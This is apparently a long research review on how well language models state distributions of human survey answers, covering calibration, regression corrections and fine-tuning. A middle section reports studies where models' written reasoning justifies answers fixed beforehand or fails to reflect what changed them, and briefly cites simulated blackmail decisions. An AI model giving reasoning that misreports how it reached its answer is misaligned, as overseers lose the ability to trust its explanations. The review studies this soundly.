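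The method worked badly on competition mathematics, where a chain of thought usually leads to one result without a natural list of alternatives. Asking for a distribution instead of a single confidence score lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and raised its calibration error from 0.239 to 0.305. Extra training with a reward for good calibration reversed both changes.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. The version of Qwen3-4B built for long chains of thought had a higher calibration error than the ordinary version on three of the five datasets when both gave full distributions. For both long-reasoning models tested, though, the full distribution had a lower average error than the other two formats.

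### Why the benefit may not carry over to opinions

Good reasoning about a factual question rules out wrong answers. A medical student who realises that a symptom does not fit a disease should give that disease a lower probability. On a survey question, ruling out options this way can make a model's estimates worse. In the vaccine example, reasoning through the evidence for vaccines may lead a model to rule out "not at all" as unreasonable, but 10% of people still choose it. Estimating their share requires information about how people answer, which the model may not be able to work out from the merits of the options.

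The scores in the table also depend only on the probability of the top answer. Suppose people's answers split 60/14/13/13 and a model states 60/40/0/0. The model's top percentage is correct, but its TV from the survey result is 0.26.

The researchers scored Qwen3-4B's full distributions on three datasets, using a Brier score that sums the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. A uniform guess among K options scores 1 − 1/K, which is always below 1. The model scored 0.387 on one set of medical exam questions but 1.190 on a harder set, worse than a uniform guess. Yet on the harder set, asking for a distribution had cut the calibration error from 0.808 to 0.472. The model's confidence in its top answer can therefore become much better calibrated while the distribution as a whole remains very inaccurate.

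Models are often overconfident about factual answers, so making them consider alternatives moves their confidence in the right direction. But stated survey distributions already cover every option, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments they were somewhat flatter than the human answers, so more attention to the alternatives could make them worse by flattening them further.

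## Does the distribution express the model's reasoning?

When a model reasons before it states percentages, a reader may take the reasoning as an explanation of the numbers. That can be a mistake even when the numbers match a survey. Here is an invented reply to a question about whether schools should teach first aid:

> First aid is useful and uncontroversial, so most people would agree. A few might object to the cost. Strongly agree 25%, agree 25%, disagree 25%, strongly disagree 25%.

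The percentages contradict the text, because they show only half of the people agreeing. If the reply had ended with 40/35/15/10, the numbers would fit the text, but the model might have given them whatever it wrote first. The numbers also might not reflect the model's own uncertainty, because Jang and colleagues found that a model that states a spread-out distribution may still choose the same option every time.

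A model can also be unsure of its estimate. The reply 25/25/25/25 could mean that people divide evenly or that the model has no information about how they divide. Similarly, if a model gives equal odds to 80% of people agreeing and to 20% agreeing, its average estimate is 50%, although neither possibility is close to 50%. The percentages don't distinguish an even split from uncertainty, so a reader would have to look for the difference in the text.

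No study appears to have directly measured whether stated survey distributions match the reasoning that precedes them. Researchers often don't allow any reasoning in the response. For example, Grief-Albert and colleagues told their instruction-tuned models to return only percentages. The available evidence comes from related tasks, such as choosing a single survey answer or estimating the probability of an event.

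### Guessing the answer from the reasoning

The closest test used single answers rather than distributions. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025), models reasoned about an OpinionQA question and then predicted a named group's most common answer. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the question and the reasoning, without separate information about the group, and guessed which answer the first model had given.

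On 1,000 examples, the guess was right 95.7% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 79.1% for Llama 3 8B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised Llama's own accuracy from 53.5% to 72.3%, but the guess was then right 70.3% of the time, so Llama's reasoning had become a worse guide to its answers.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues read 20 chains of thought from a second dataset, about moral dilemmas. The judge had guessed the answer wrongly from each one, and in all 20 the model had weighed several points of view. Such a chain makes a single answer hard to predict, but it could help predict a distribution because it mentions the people who would disagree. A test with percentages might therefore rank the models differently.

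The high scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a chain may begin with words such as "As a liberal" that reveal the group. The judge could then guess from what it knows about liberals, without following the argument.

### Explanations for false survey results

In *Reliability of Distribution Predictions by LLMs*, Suzuki, Katayama and colleagues (2025) changed the model's explanation and checked whether the predicted percentages changed to match. They used 714 three-option questions from Yahoo! News Polls, a Japanese website where visitors vote freely. On one question, 81% of voters expected the Dodgers to win baseball's World Series, 14% expected the Yankees to, and 5% were not sure.

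The researchers made two false versions of each result. The "swapped" version exchanges the two highest percentages, so that 81% expect the Yankees to win. The "reversed" version exchanges the highest and lowest, so that 81% are not sure.

They then described the real and false results to ten open models without giving the percentages. Some prompts ranked the options, and others gave rough sizes, such as "very high" for 75% or more. In further runs, a model first wrote a short explanation of why people had answered this way. A separate prompt then gave it this explanation, with any numbers removed, and asked for the percentages.

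The researchers compared each prediction with the result described in the prompt, whether real or false. They summed the absolute differences, which gives twice the TV used here. A model that only follows the description should be equally accurate in both cases, because the false versions contain the same three percentages as the real one. A model that also uses its knowledge of public opinion should do worse on the false versions.

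Suppose a model always gives 60% to the first-ranked option, 25% to the second and 15% to the third. Its TV is 0.21 from the real World Series result and from each of the two false versions. Suppose another model reads the reversed ranking and predicts 25% for the Dodgers, 35% for the Yankees and 40% for "not sure". Its prediction keeps the reversed ranking but moves towards the real result, and its TV from the reversed version is 0.41.

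True descriptions improved every model's predictions. With false descriptions, accuracy generally fell more for the reversed versions than for the swapped ones, which suggests that the models made some use of their own knowledge. How far they resisted varied:

| Models | Response to false descriptions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters | Larger models resisted more |
| OLMo-2 13B at successive stages of training | Resisted more after preference optimisation than after supervised fine-tuning alone |
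| Two models trained on Japanese text | The 70-billion-parameter Llama resisted more than the 13-billion-parameter llm-jp-3 |

The other two models were versions of Qwen2.5 for writing code. The Llama model's average predictions sometimes broke limits that every distribution must meet. For example, the highest-ranked of three options must have at least a third of the answers.

Suzuki and colleagues consider a model uncritical if it follows a false explanation. That seems harsh, because the prompt told the models to use the explanation to make their predictions, and real polls sometimes have surprising results. The experiment also shows that a stronger link between explanation and percentages is not always better. The larger models' percentages depended less on the explanation than the smaller models' did and more on what they had learned in training, which kept them closer to real opinion.

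The explanations were part of the prompt, however. A model may treat them differently from reasoning it has just written itself.

### Whether the written reasoning matters

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how a model's own reasoning affects the probabilities it states. In one task, models estimated the probability that one version of a survey experiment would produce a higher average response than another. The other tasks concerned kidney disease and the party game Werewolf.

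Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate chains of thought about each case and stated a probability five times after each chain. Over 30 cases per task, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which chain came before. Because the question stayed the same and the chains were random samples, this is good evidence that the text influenced the probabilities. The influence may still have been small, since half of the variation would hardly matter if all 25 probabilities for a case lay between 58% and 62%.

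There is also evidence that much of an estimate can be fixed before the reasoning starts. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained to forecast news events. When they made a 32-billion-parameter model answer before reasoning, its answer and confidence were mostly the same as after reasoning. They also removed influential articles from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter version. In 23% of the cases where the removal strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning did not change accordingly.

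These findings may be compatible. A model could get its main estimate from the question and then adjust it by a few points while reasoning.

A model's general habit can also fix its answer before it reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both of these. It correctly reasoned on the first question that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern, but on the second it argued that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of one another.

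Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two and the errors fitted a wider lean towards "yes" or "no". The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Rewording a question may make a model recall different facts, in which case the reasoning would still have led to the answer. But the researchers found signs of the lean inside a model before its reasoning began, which supports the idea that the reasoning justified an answer the model already favoured.

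A habit of stating nearly uniform percentages could similarly lead the model to write a plausible case for divided opinion on any question.

Reasoning can also stay nearly the same while the answer changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document under one prompt and rejected it under another. The two chains of thought had an average similarity of 0.784, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.817 when both answers were the same and 0.140 for unrelated questions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning differed reliably more when its answer changed, and that result comes from just 12 cases.

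This is only weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect. A single sentence can reverse a conclusion without changing the overall similarity much, and the two prompts gave different instructions about whether to trust the document. The result is still a reason for caution when comparing survey reasoning with percentages, because two chains could list the same reasons for and against a policy and then give different splits, such as 60/40 and 40/60.

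The models' confidence ratings contained a little information that the arguments did not. On obscure questions, models were slightly more confident when they had known the fact beforehand. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence.

### Describing the model's own answers

*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can describe the range of answers it would give. Its measure, SelfReflect, compares a written summary with answers sampled from the same model.

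Suppose a model is asked for the main city of France and usually answers Paris, but sometimes Toulouse or Marseille. The researchers take a newly sampled answer, such as "The main city is Marseille", and hide one word. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary mentions only Paris, the second model will give "Marseille" much less probability after reading it than after reading the samples. The score is

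SelfReflect = average of W( P(word | summary), P(word | samples) )

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of word probabilities. In both cases the second model also sees the question and the rest of the answer. The average covers the words (except very common ones) in 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset. A lower score is better, and 0 means that the summary is as informative as the samples.

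The measure picks up fairly small differences. On 94% of questions, it ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities or details. On 83%, it ranked a summary with percentages above one that only listed the possible answers.

The researchers tested 16 instruction-tuned models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000. The single answer is the reply a model gives at temperature 0, without describing alternatives.

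| Model | Single answer | Summary on request | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking models to summarize all the possible answers did not generally help, and when they reasoned first, 13 of the 16 did worse than with a single answer. Four models trained to reason at length also did worse than with single answers. But when models read 20 of their own sampled answers before writing the summary, scores improved for 15 of the 16 and stayed the same for the other.

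A summary that gives only one answer is hard to improve on because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so on half of the questions, and a summary that lists several answers misdescribes the model in those cases. On 36% of questions, its samples all gave the same answer, but its reasoning led to a summary that listed several. The reasoning described what might be true rather than how the model would answer.

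Letting the model read the samples avoids this problem, but it only shows that the model can summarise text, not that it can detect its own uncertainty without the samples.

SelfReflect is unnecessary for a survey question with fixed options, because a researcher can directly compare the model's stated percentages with how often it gives each answer when asked repeatedly. Showing the model its own answers could make the percentages match those frequencies. But if all 20 answers were "agree", a faithful summary would give "agree" 100%, which would usually be a poor estimate of public opinion.

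Other results are more favourable to self-reports. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different requests about the same event, including probabilities, bets and decisions, then inferred the single degree of belief that best predicted its replies. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from the other replies. A stated probability can be a good guide to how a model will act on a yes-or-no event. The experiment did not test percentages assigned across several survey options.

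*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the outcome of their own reasoning. Each model reasoned through ethical dilemmas ten times and gave probabilities for two possible actions. In separate calls, it predicted those probabilities without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the probabilities it gave after reasoning than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. Models also generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

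However, a language model can make successful predictions without relying on self-knowledge. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines, a simple statistical model given only a numerical representation of the input predicts the outcome as well as the language model does. Features of the question may therefore be enough to predict the outcome.

### Editing the reasoning behind survey percentages

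Changing a model's reasoning while keeping the survey question fixed would test directly whether the reasoning influences the percentages. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran this kind of test on tasks with single answers. They began the reasoning of 12 open models with a flawed argument for a different answer and let the models continue. They counted a case as faithful if the reasoning and answer were coherent both with and without the inserted argument, and if inserting it changed the reasoning or the answer.

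By this definition, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful, mostly because the output became incoherent after the insertion. For example, a model might continue the flawed argument and then give its original answer without explanation. The share of faithful cases was 24% for coding, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. Survey estimates may be more like the legal questions, since several lines of argument are often defensible.

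The definition is too strict in counting a model as unfaithful when it points out the flaw and keeps its original answer, since this may be the best response. A survey test would need to record such corrections separately.

The test could start with chains of thought that contain no percentages, so that the model cannot copy them. The researcher would replace a sentence about what most people think with one that says the opposite, then have the model state its percentages immediately. A neutral replacement would serve as a control, because even irrelevant text can change a model's output. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a neutral sentence to partly finished reasoning changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

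Each version would need many replies, whose percentages the researcher would average. The effect of the edit would then be

Effect = TV(edited, original) − TV(neutral, original)

The invented figures below show two possible results for the vaccine question, after an edit that claims most people distrust vaccines.

| Version of the reasoning | Average percentages | TV from original |
|---|---|---|
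| Original | 45/30/15/10 | – |
| Neutral edit | 43/31/16/10 | 0.02 |
| Opposite claim, strong influence | 20/30/25/25 | 0.25 |
| Opposite claim, little influence | 44/30/16/10 | 0.01 |

In the first case, the effect is 0.23 and the percentages move in the direction of the edit. In the second, the opposite claim changes the percentages no more than the neutral edit does. The result should include the direction of the shift as well as its size, because a large shift towards unrelated options would not show that the model had followed the argument.

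The wording of the edits could affect the outcome. In simulated decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that sentences written by researchers or taken from other contexts had little effect, while alternatives the model produced at the same point had much larger effects. A survey test should therefore have the model write several continuations and use one that reaches the opposite conclusion.

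A model might also behave differently if it noticed that its chain of thought had been edited. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models are only slightly able to detect such edits, so this is probably a smaller problem.

A small effect could have two explanations. Reasoning may have little or no effect on the model's distributions in general, or what the model learned about vaccines in training may outweigh this particular claim, as prior knowledge did for the larger models in the experiment with false poll results. Including obscure questions, on which the model has little prior knowledge, would help distinguish these explanations.

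The test would mostly be limited to open models. Han and colleagues note that companies often block edits to their models' reasoning, and that these models tend to treat reasoning pasted into a prompt as something the user wrote.

A researcher could check whether the percentages agree with the reasoning by having a second model estimate the percentages from the reasoning alone, then computing the total variation distance between the two distributions. This would catch the invented first-aid reply but miss subtler mismatches, because "most people would agree" fits 55% as well as 90%.

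### Useful percentages with unfaithful explanations

Someone who only needs a forecast may not care whether the model's explanation is faithful, because they can compare the percentages with a survey without reading the explanation. Han and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its reasoning after accounting for differences between models and tasks.

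Unfaithful text can even be helpful, as in the summaries that Kirchhof and colleagues collected. Reasoning first usually made a summary less faithful to the model's own answers, but the summary included the correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a single answer. Sometimes the summary listed a correct answer that the model would rarely choose.

This defence works only if someone has checked the model's percentages against survey data on similar questions. Without that check, a reader may rely on the reasoning to judge whether an estimate is plausible, but reasoning that had no influence on the numbers cannot support them. The defence also does not apply when the reader wants to learn from the reasoning itself. For example, a model might correctly estimate that 25% of people have little or no trust in vaccines and attribute this to fear of side effects. A survey could confirm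 the percentage without showing that fear of side effects is the reason.

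## Correcting the distributions with human survey data

If a model's percentages are consistently wrong in the same way, a researcher can use some real survey results to learn the pattern and correct new replies. Temperature scaling does this with one adjustable number. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* tests a more flexible correction on 15 models from the Claude, Llama, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Qwen families.

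The study uses 14 questions from the Wellcome Global Monitor, 38 from OpinionQA and 40 from the World Values Survey. The researchers split each survey's respondents into groups by one characteristic at a time, such as age, income or region, which gave 4,500 human distributions in total.

The study compared distributions the model stated, averaged over three replies, with distributions built from repeated sampling and from one answer to each of five paraphrases of the question. Only some prompts named a group.

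### How the correction works

The researchers used about 80% of the questions to fit the correction, 10% to choose its settings and 10% to test it. For each answer option, they paired the model's percentage with the human percentage. In their example, a model gives 60/20/20/0 and people answer 25/50/10/15, which makes four pairs: 60 and 25, 20 and 50, 20 and 10, and 0 and 15. They then fitted a regression to predict the human percentage from the model's. To correct a new reply, they put each of its percentages through the regression and rescaled the results to sum to 100.

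They fitted a separate regression for every combination of survey, model, method and prompt type, 270 in all. For each combination, they picked the best of three types of regression: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and ridge and lasso, which are linear regressions that penalise large coefficients.

The regression's only input is the percentage the model gave an option. It doesn't use the question, the group or the option's meaning. In the example, the model gave the second and third options 20% each, so both get the same corrected share, although 50% of people chose the second and 10% chose the third.

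The linear version is easy to work through by hand. On four-option questions, the average share is 25% for both the model and people, so the fitted line passes through that point:

corrected share = 25% + b × (model's share − 25%)

where b is the slope. With b = 1 the reply stays the same, and with b = 0 every option gets 25%. The correction is therefore a mixture of the model's reply, with weight b, and a uniform guess. The table applies a slope of 0.4 to the confident reply from the vaccine example and to an equally confident reply that has public opinion backwards. People answer 40/35/15/10.

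| Reply | Corrected reply | TV before | TV after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10/0/0 | 51/19/15/15 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0/0/10/90 | 15/15/19/51 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 25/25/25/25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In a confident reply, 90% becomes 25 + 0.4 × 65 = 51%, and 0% becomes 25 − 0.4 × 25 = 15%. Both confident replies improve by about the same amount, but only the one that identified the most popular option ends up better than a uniform guess. A large improvement after correction is therefore not evidence that the model's reply contained any information about public opinion.

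### Large improvements and very similar scores

The next table gives the average alignment scores of the 15 models before and after correction. A score of 100 is a perfect match. The prompts named the group. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Survey | Paraphrases | Repeated sampling | Stated distribution | Uniform guess (probable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 68.1 → 84.0 | 63.7 → 83.9 | 79.4 → 86.9 | 81.8 |
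| OpinionQA | 76.6 → 89.2 | 73.4 → 89.0 | 82.9 → 86.4 | 88.4 |
| World Values Survey | 63.1 → 80.9 | 61.5 → 80.4 | 75.4 → 83.8 | 80.3 |

The correction raised the score in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model, method and prompt. Across both kinds of prompt, the two methods based on single answers gained about 17 points on average, while stated distributions gained about 6. The researchers conclude that the choice of model and method matters less after correction.

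The scores may have become similar because the correction removed most of what distinguished the models. For prompts without a group, the study reports corrected World Values Survey scores for 44 combinations of model and method. Of these, 25 had a corrected score of exactly 80.3, although their original scores ranged from 42.9 to 84.5.

This would happen if the regression predicted the same share for every option. Rescaling would then produce a uniform distribution, whatever the model had replied. The study does not report the score of a uniform guess, but 80.3 is probably that score.

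A further test supports this reading. When the researchers trained the regressions only on the other two surveys, most models had a corrected score of exactly 88.4 on OpinionQA with the paraphrase method. The same score recurs among the regressions trained on OpinionQA itself. A uniform distribution gets the same score regardless of the training data, whereas the scores should have varied if the regressions had learned typical human percentages. On the Wellcome survey, the recurring score is 81.8.

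The settings for lasso regression could explain why so many scores are identical to the decimal. Lasso sets the slope to exactly 0 when the covariance between the model's shares and people's shares is no larger than a chosen penalty, and the smallest penalty the researchers tried was 0.1. Suppose a model always puts 100% on the most popular of four options, and that this option has an average share of p among people. If shares run from 0 to 1, as in the study's examples, then

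covariance = p/4 − 1/16

which is above 0.1 only if p is above 65%. On questions where people are more divided than that, lasso would return a uniform distribution even for a model that always identified the most popular answer.

The improvements look much smaller next to the score of a uniform guess. For the methods based on single answers, the corrected averages in the table are at most about two points above that score. The correction mostly turned badly overconfident distributions into nearly flat ones.

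The corrected stated distributions scored about five points above the uniform score on the Wellcome survey and three to four points above it on the World Values Survey, so the correction retained some of the models' knowledge on these two surveys. For example, the correction raised OLMo-2 7B Instruct from 86.0 to 89.8 on the World Values Survey. On OpinionQA, however, the corrected stated distributions averaged two points below the uniform score. The newer of the two Claude 3.5 versions scored 91.9 on OpinionQA without correction and 91.6 with it.

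These comparisons rest on only about nine test questions, and a uniform guess might do unusually well on those. Reporting scores for two baselines that don't need a language model would show how much the correction adds. One is the uniform guess, and the other is the average share of people who chose the first, second, third and fourth options in the training questions.

### A few examples are enough, but not for every group

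The correction needed few examples of human data, each consisting of one group's full distribution on one question. Its error usually stopped falling after one to ten examples. With five, groups scored at most 2.4 points lower than with the full training data. Putting the same five examples in the prompt instead gave less consistent improvements.

The researchers see needing only a few examples as a practical advantage, and it does help anybody who can afford only a small survey. But a few examples would also be enough if the correction mainly flattens the replies, because it takes only a few to show that the replies are too concentrated. On OpinionQA, corrections learned from five examples even did better than corrections learned from the full training data. Their average score for the stated distributions of five models was 88.3, almost exactly that of a uniform guess, compared with 86.5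 for the full data.

The effect varied by group. The table shows average scores for the same five models' stated distributions when the prompts named no group.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Western Africa | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| Very conservative Americans | 76.8 | 80.0 |
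| Moderate Americans | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Very liberal Americans | 80.7 | 83.7 |

The prompts named no group, so each model gave only one distribution per question. The correction moved that distribution closer to some groups' answers and further from others'. Llama 3.2 90B's score rose 10 points for Central Africa and fell 11 for Australia and New Zealand. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large had identical corrected scores in every group, such as 82.4 for people with low incomes. The differences between groups came entirely from the human answers, as in the rankings from the census experiment.

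The groups' scores varied less after correction, which the researchers take as a sign that models exaggerate differences between groups. Flattening every reply would have the same effect, so this is weak evidence of exaggeration. The researchers also suggest fitting a separate regression for each group, but they did not test this.

### Surveys that played no part in the correction

A correction is most useful where no survey data exist yet. In the test with one survey left out, the corrected distributions were closer to people's answers than the uncorrected ones in 85.5% of combinations for the Wellcome survey, 90.6% for the World Values Survey and 92.8% for OpinionQA.

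A uniform guess again does nearly as well or better in two of the three cases. With prompts that named the group, the corrected stated distributions averaged 85.3 on the Wellcome survey, 88.0 on OpinionQA and 77.9 on the World Values Survey. A uniform guess probably scores 81.8, 88.4 and 80.3. The combination of model and correction clearly beat a uniform guess only on the Wellcome survey.

The researchers recommend collecting a few examples from the new survey if possible. They also warn that a correction can become outdated as opinions change.

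### Training the model itself

A regression on single percentages cannot learn that a model understands opinion on gun control better than opinion on religion. Further training of the model can, because the model reads the question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on OpinionQA. For each question, the training minimised

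Loss = −Σ H(i) ln M(i)

where H(i) is the share of people choosing option i and M(i) is the model's token probability for it. This differs from KL(H ‖ M) only by a constant, so the loss is smallest when the two distributions are the same, and it discourages narrow answers.

Jo used 70% of about 1,500 questions for training and 15% for the final test. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers.

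| Version of the model | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| After training, questions used in training | 0.12 |
| After training, new questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires the real answers, so nobody could use that method on a new survey. The trained model did almost as well without them. Jo does not report results for a uniform guess, but the trained model probably beat one, because it did better than the best single temperature, which should never be much worse than a uniform guess.

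A random split of questions makes the test easier, because surveys often ask several similar questions in a row. Jo therefore also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others, using additional Pew surveys. Training on one topic nearly always brought the model closer to people's answers on the others. The largest improvements came from training on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology companies and AI and testing on everyday uses of technology such as online dating.

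Jo concludes that what a model learns carries over best between related topics. The differences in improvement between topics support this. The improvement on almost every topic is weaker evidence, because any training that made the model less confident would probably help on every topic.

The other dataset comes from the American game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people an open question. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The model has no list of options, so it must generate the answers as well as estimate their shares. Jo trained the model on the probabilities of successive tokens, such as "um" and then "brella" for "umbrella".

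To test the result, Jo generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared the groups' probabilities with the human shares. Training lowered the average total variation distance from about 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions and to 0.60 on the training questions. The share of questions where none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% before training to 20% on new questions. The improvement was small, and the distributions remained far from the human ones.

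The training also had side effects. After training on opinion questions, the model did worse on almost all of 15 topics from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and was less confident in its answers. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on all 15, but it left about one in three stories unfinished and wrote jokes without punchlines, including one that ended after the question of why the scarecrow had won an award. Jo suggests that training on option letters interfered with choosing letters on another test, but did not test this. The side effects could be smaller in a larger model.

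A regression leaves the model unchanged, so it avoids these problems. If the model were trained instead, someone who also wanted to use it for other work would have to keep a separate trained copy for the surveys.

### Looking up related survey questions

Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, combine training with real survey results for each new question. Domain shift means a change of subject or population between the training data and the test. Their method, Evi-DA, starts from a multiple-choice question and a target country, then works in three steps:

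1. It retrieves related questions from the World Values Survey, along with how people answered them.
2. The model predicts a rough profile of the values each option expresses, based on a scale by the political scientist Christian Welzel.
3. The model uses this information to state the country's distribution.

The two-stage training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards correct value profiles, distributions close to the survey results, the right output format and less cultural bias.

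Across several open models, Evi-DA reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers by up to 44% on average compared with strong alternatives. The tests included questions from outside the training domain.

The regression applies the same rule to every question, but Evi-DA can make different adjustments for different countries and subjects. If a country's people gave unusually divided answers to three related questions, the model can adjust its prediction accordingly. In principle, this makes Evi-DA better suited to new questions. However, the retrieved answers are informative by themselves, like the example distributions in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, so the 44% does not measure the language model's own knowledge. A fair test of the model's contribution would compare Evi-DA with a plain average of the retrieved distributions.

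### Answers that go together

All these corrections aim to match the shares on each question separately. A survey also shows how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a population supports policy A and half supports policy B, but most supporters of one oppose the other. The table compares this population with simulated people whose answers to the two questions are independent.

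| | Support both | Support only A | Support only B | Support neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Simulated people | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The simulation matches the real distribution of answers to each question exactly (TV = 0). But the correlation between the two answers is −0.6 among the real people and 0 among the simulated ones. A researcher using the simulation to estimate how many people would accept both policies would get 25%, when the real figure is 10%.

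*Beyond Marginal Distributions* argues that tests of survey simulations should include such correlations. The researchers compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT as ways of making Phi-3-mini answer as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. OpinionGPT is a set of versions of the model, each trained further on Reddit forums where members of one group answer questions. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

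OpinionGPT's shares were closer to the human ones than the personas' were for eight of the ten groups. To compare correlations, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale, then correlated the averages for each pair of questions across the ten groups. For example, if groups that place more importance on family also have more respect for authority, those two questions have a positive correlation. The researchers then measured how well the simulated correlations matched the human ones, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

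| Source of the answers | Match across pairs of questions | Match across pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the respondents compared with the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods failed badly, and noise in the survey cannot be the reason, because the two halves of the human data matched almost perfectly. OpinionGPT had better shares than persona prompting but a worse match. On individual questions, though, its correlations were slightly closer in size to the human ones, with a typical error of 0.638 compared with 0.679 for persona prompting.

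The experiment shows that fairly small errors can destroy the pattern of differences between groups. Suppose the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women, and the model gives 0.48 and 0.52. Each average is off by only 0.04, but the difference is reversed. The experiment does not quite establish that a model can match the shares on every question and still get the correlations wrong, because the researchers calculated the correlations from group averages, which depend only on the shares. A model with exactly the right shares for all ten groups would therefore match the correlations perfectly.

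The regression correction has the same problem when the prompt names no group. Every group then gets the same distribution, and so the same average, which means no correlation across groups can be computed.

The example with two policies concerns correlations between individual people's answers, which even perfectly accurate shares for each question don't determine. The experiment could not measure these correlations because the model answered each question separately, without a record of the simulated person's earlier answers. It also used only one small model and did not ask for stated distributions, so larger models might preserve more of the pattern.

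The researchers suggest having a model complete the whole questionnaire, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. In the census experiment, questionnaires completed this way were still easy to tell from real ones. But the models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier and had no training on survey answers, so the approach has not been tested together with the corrections described here.
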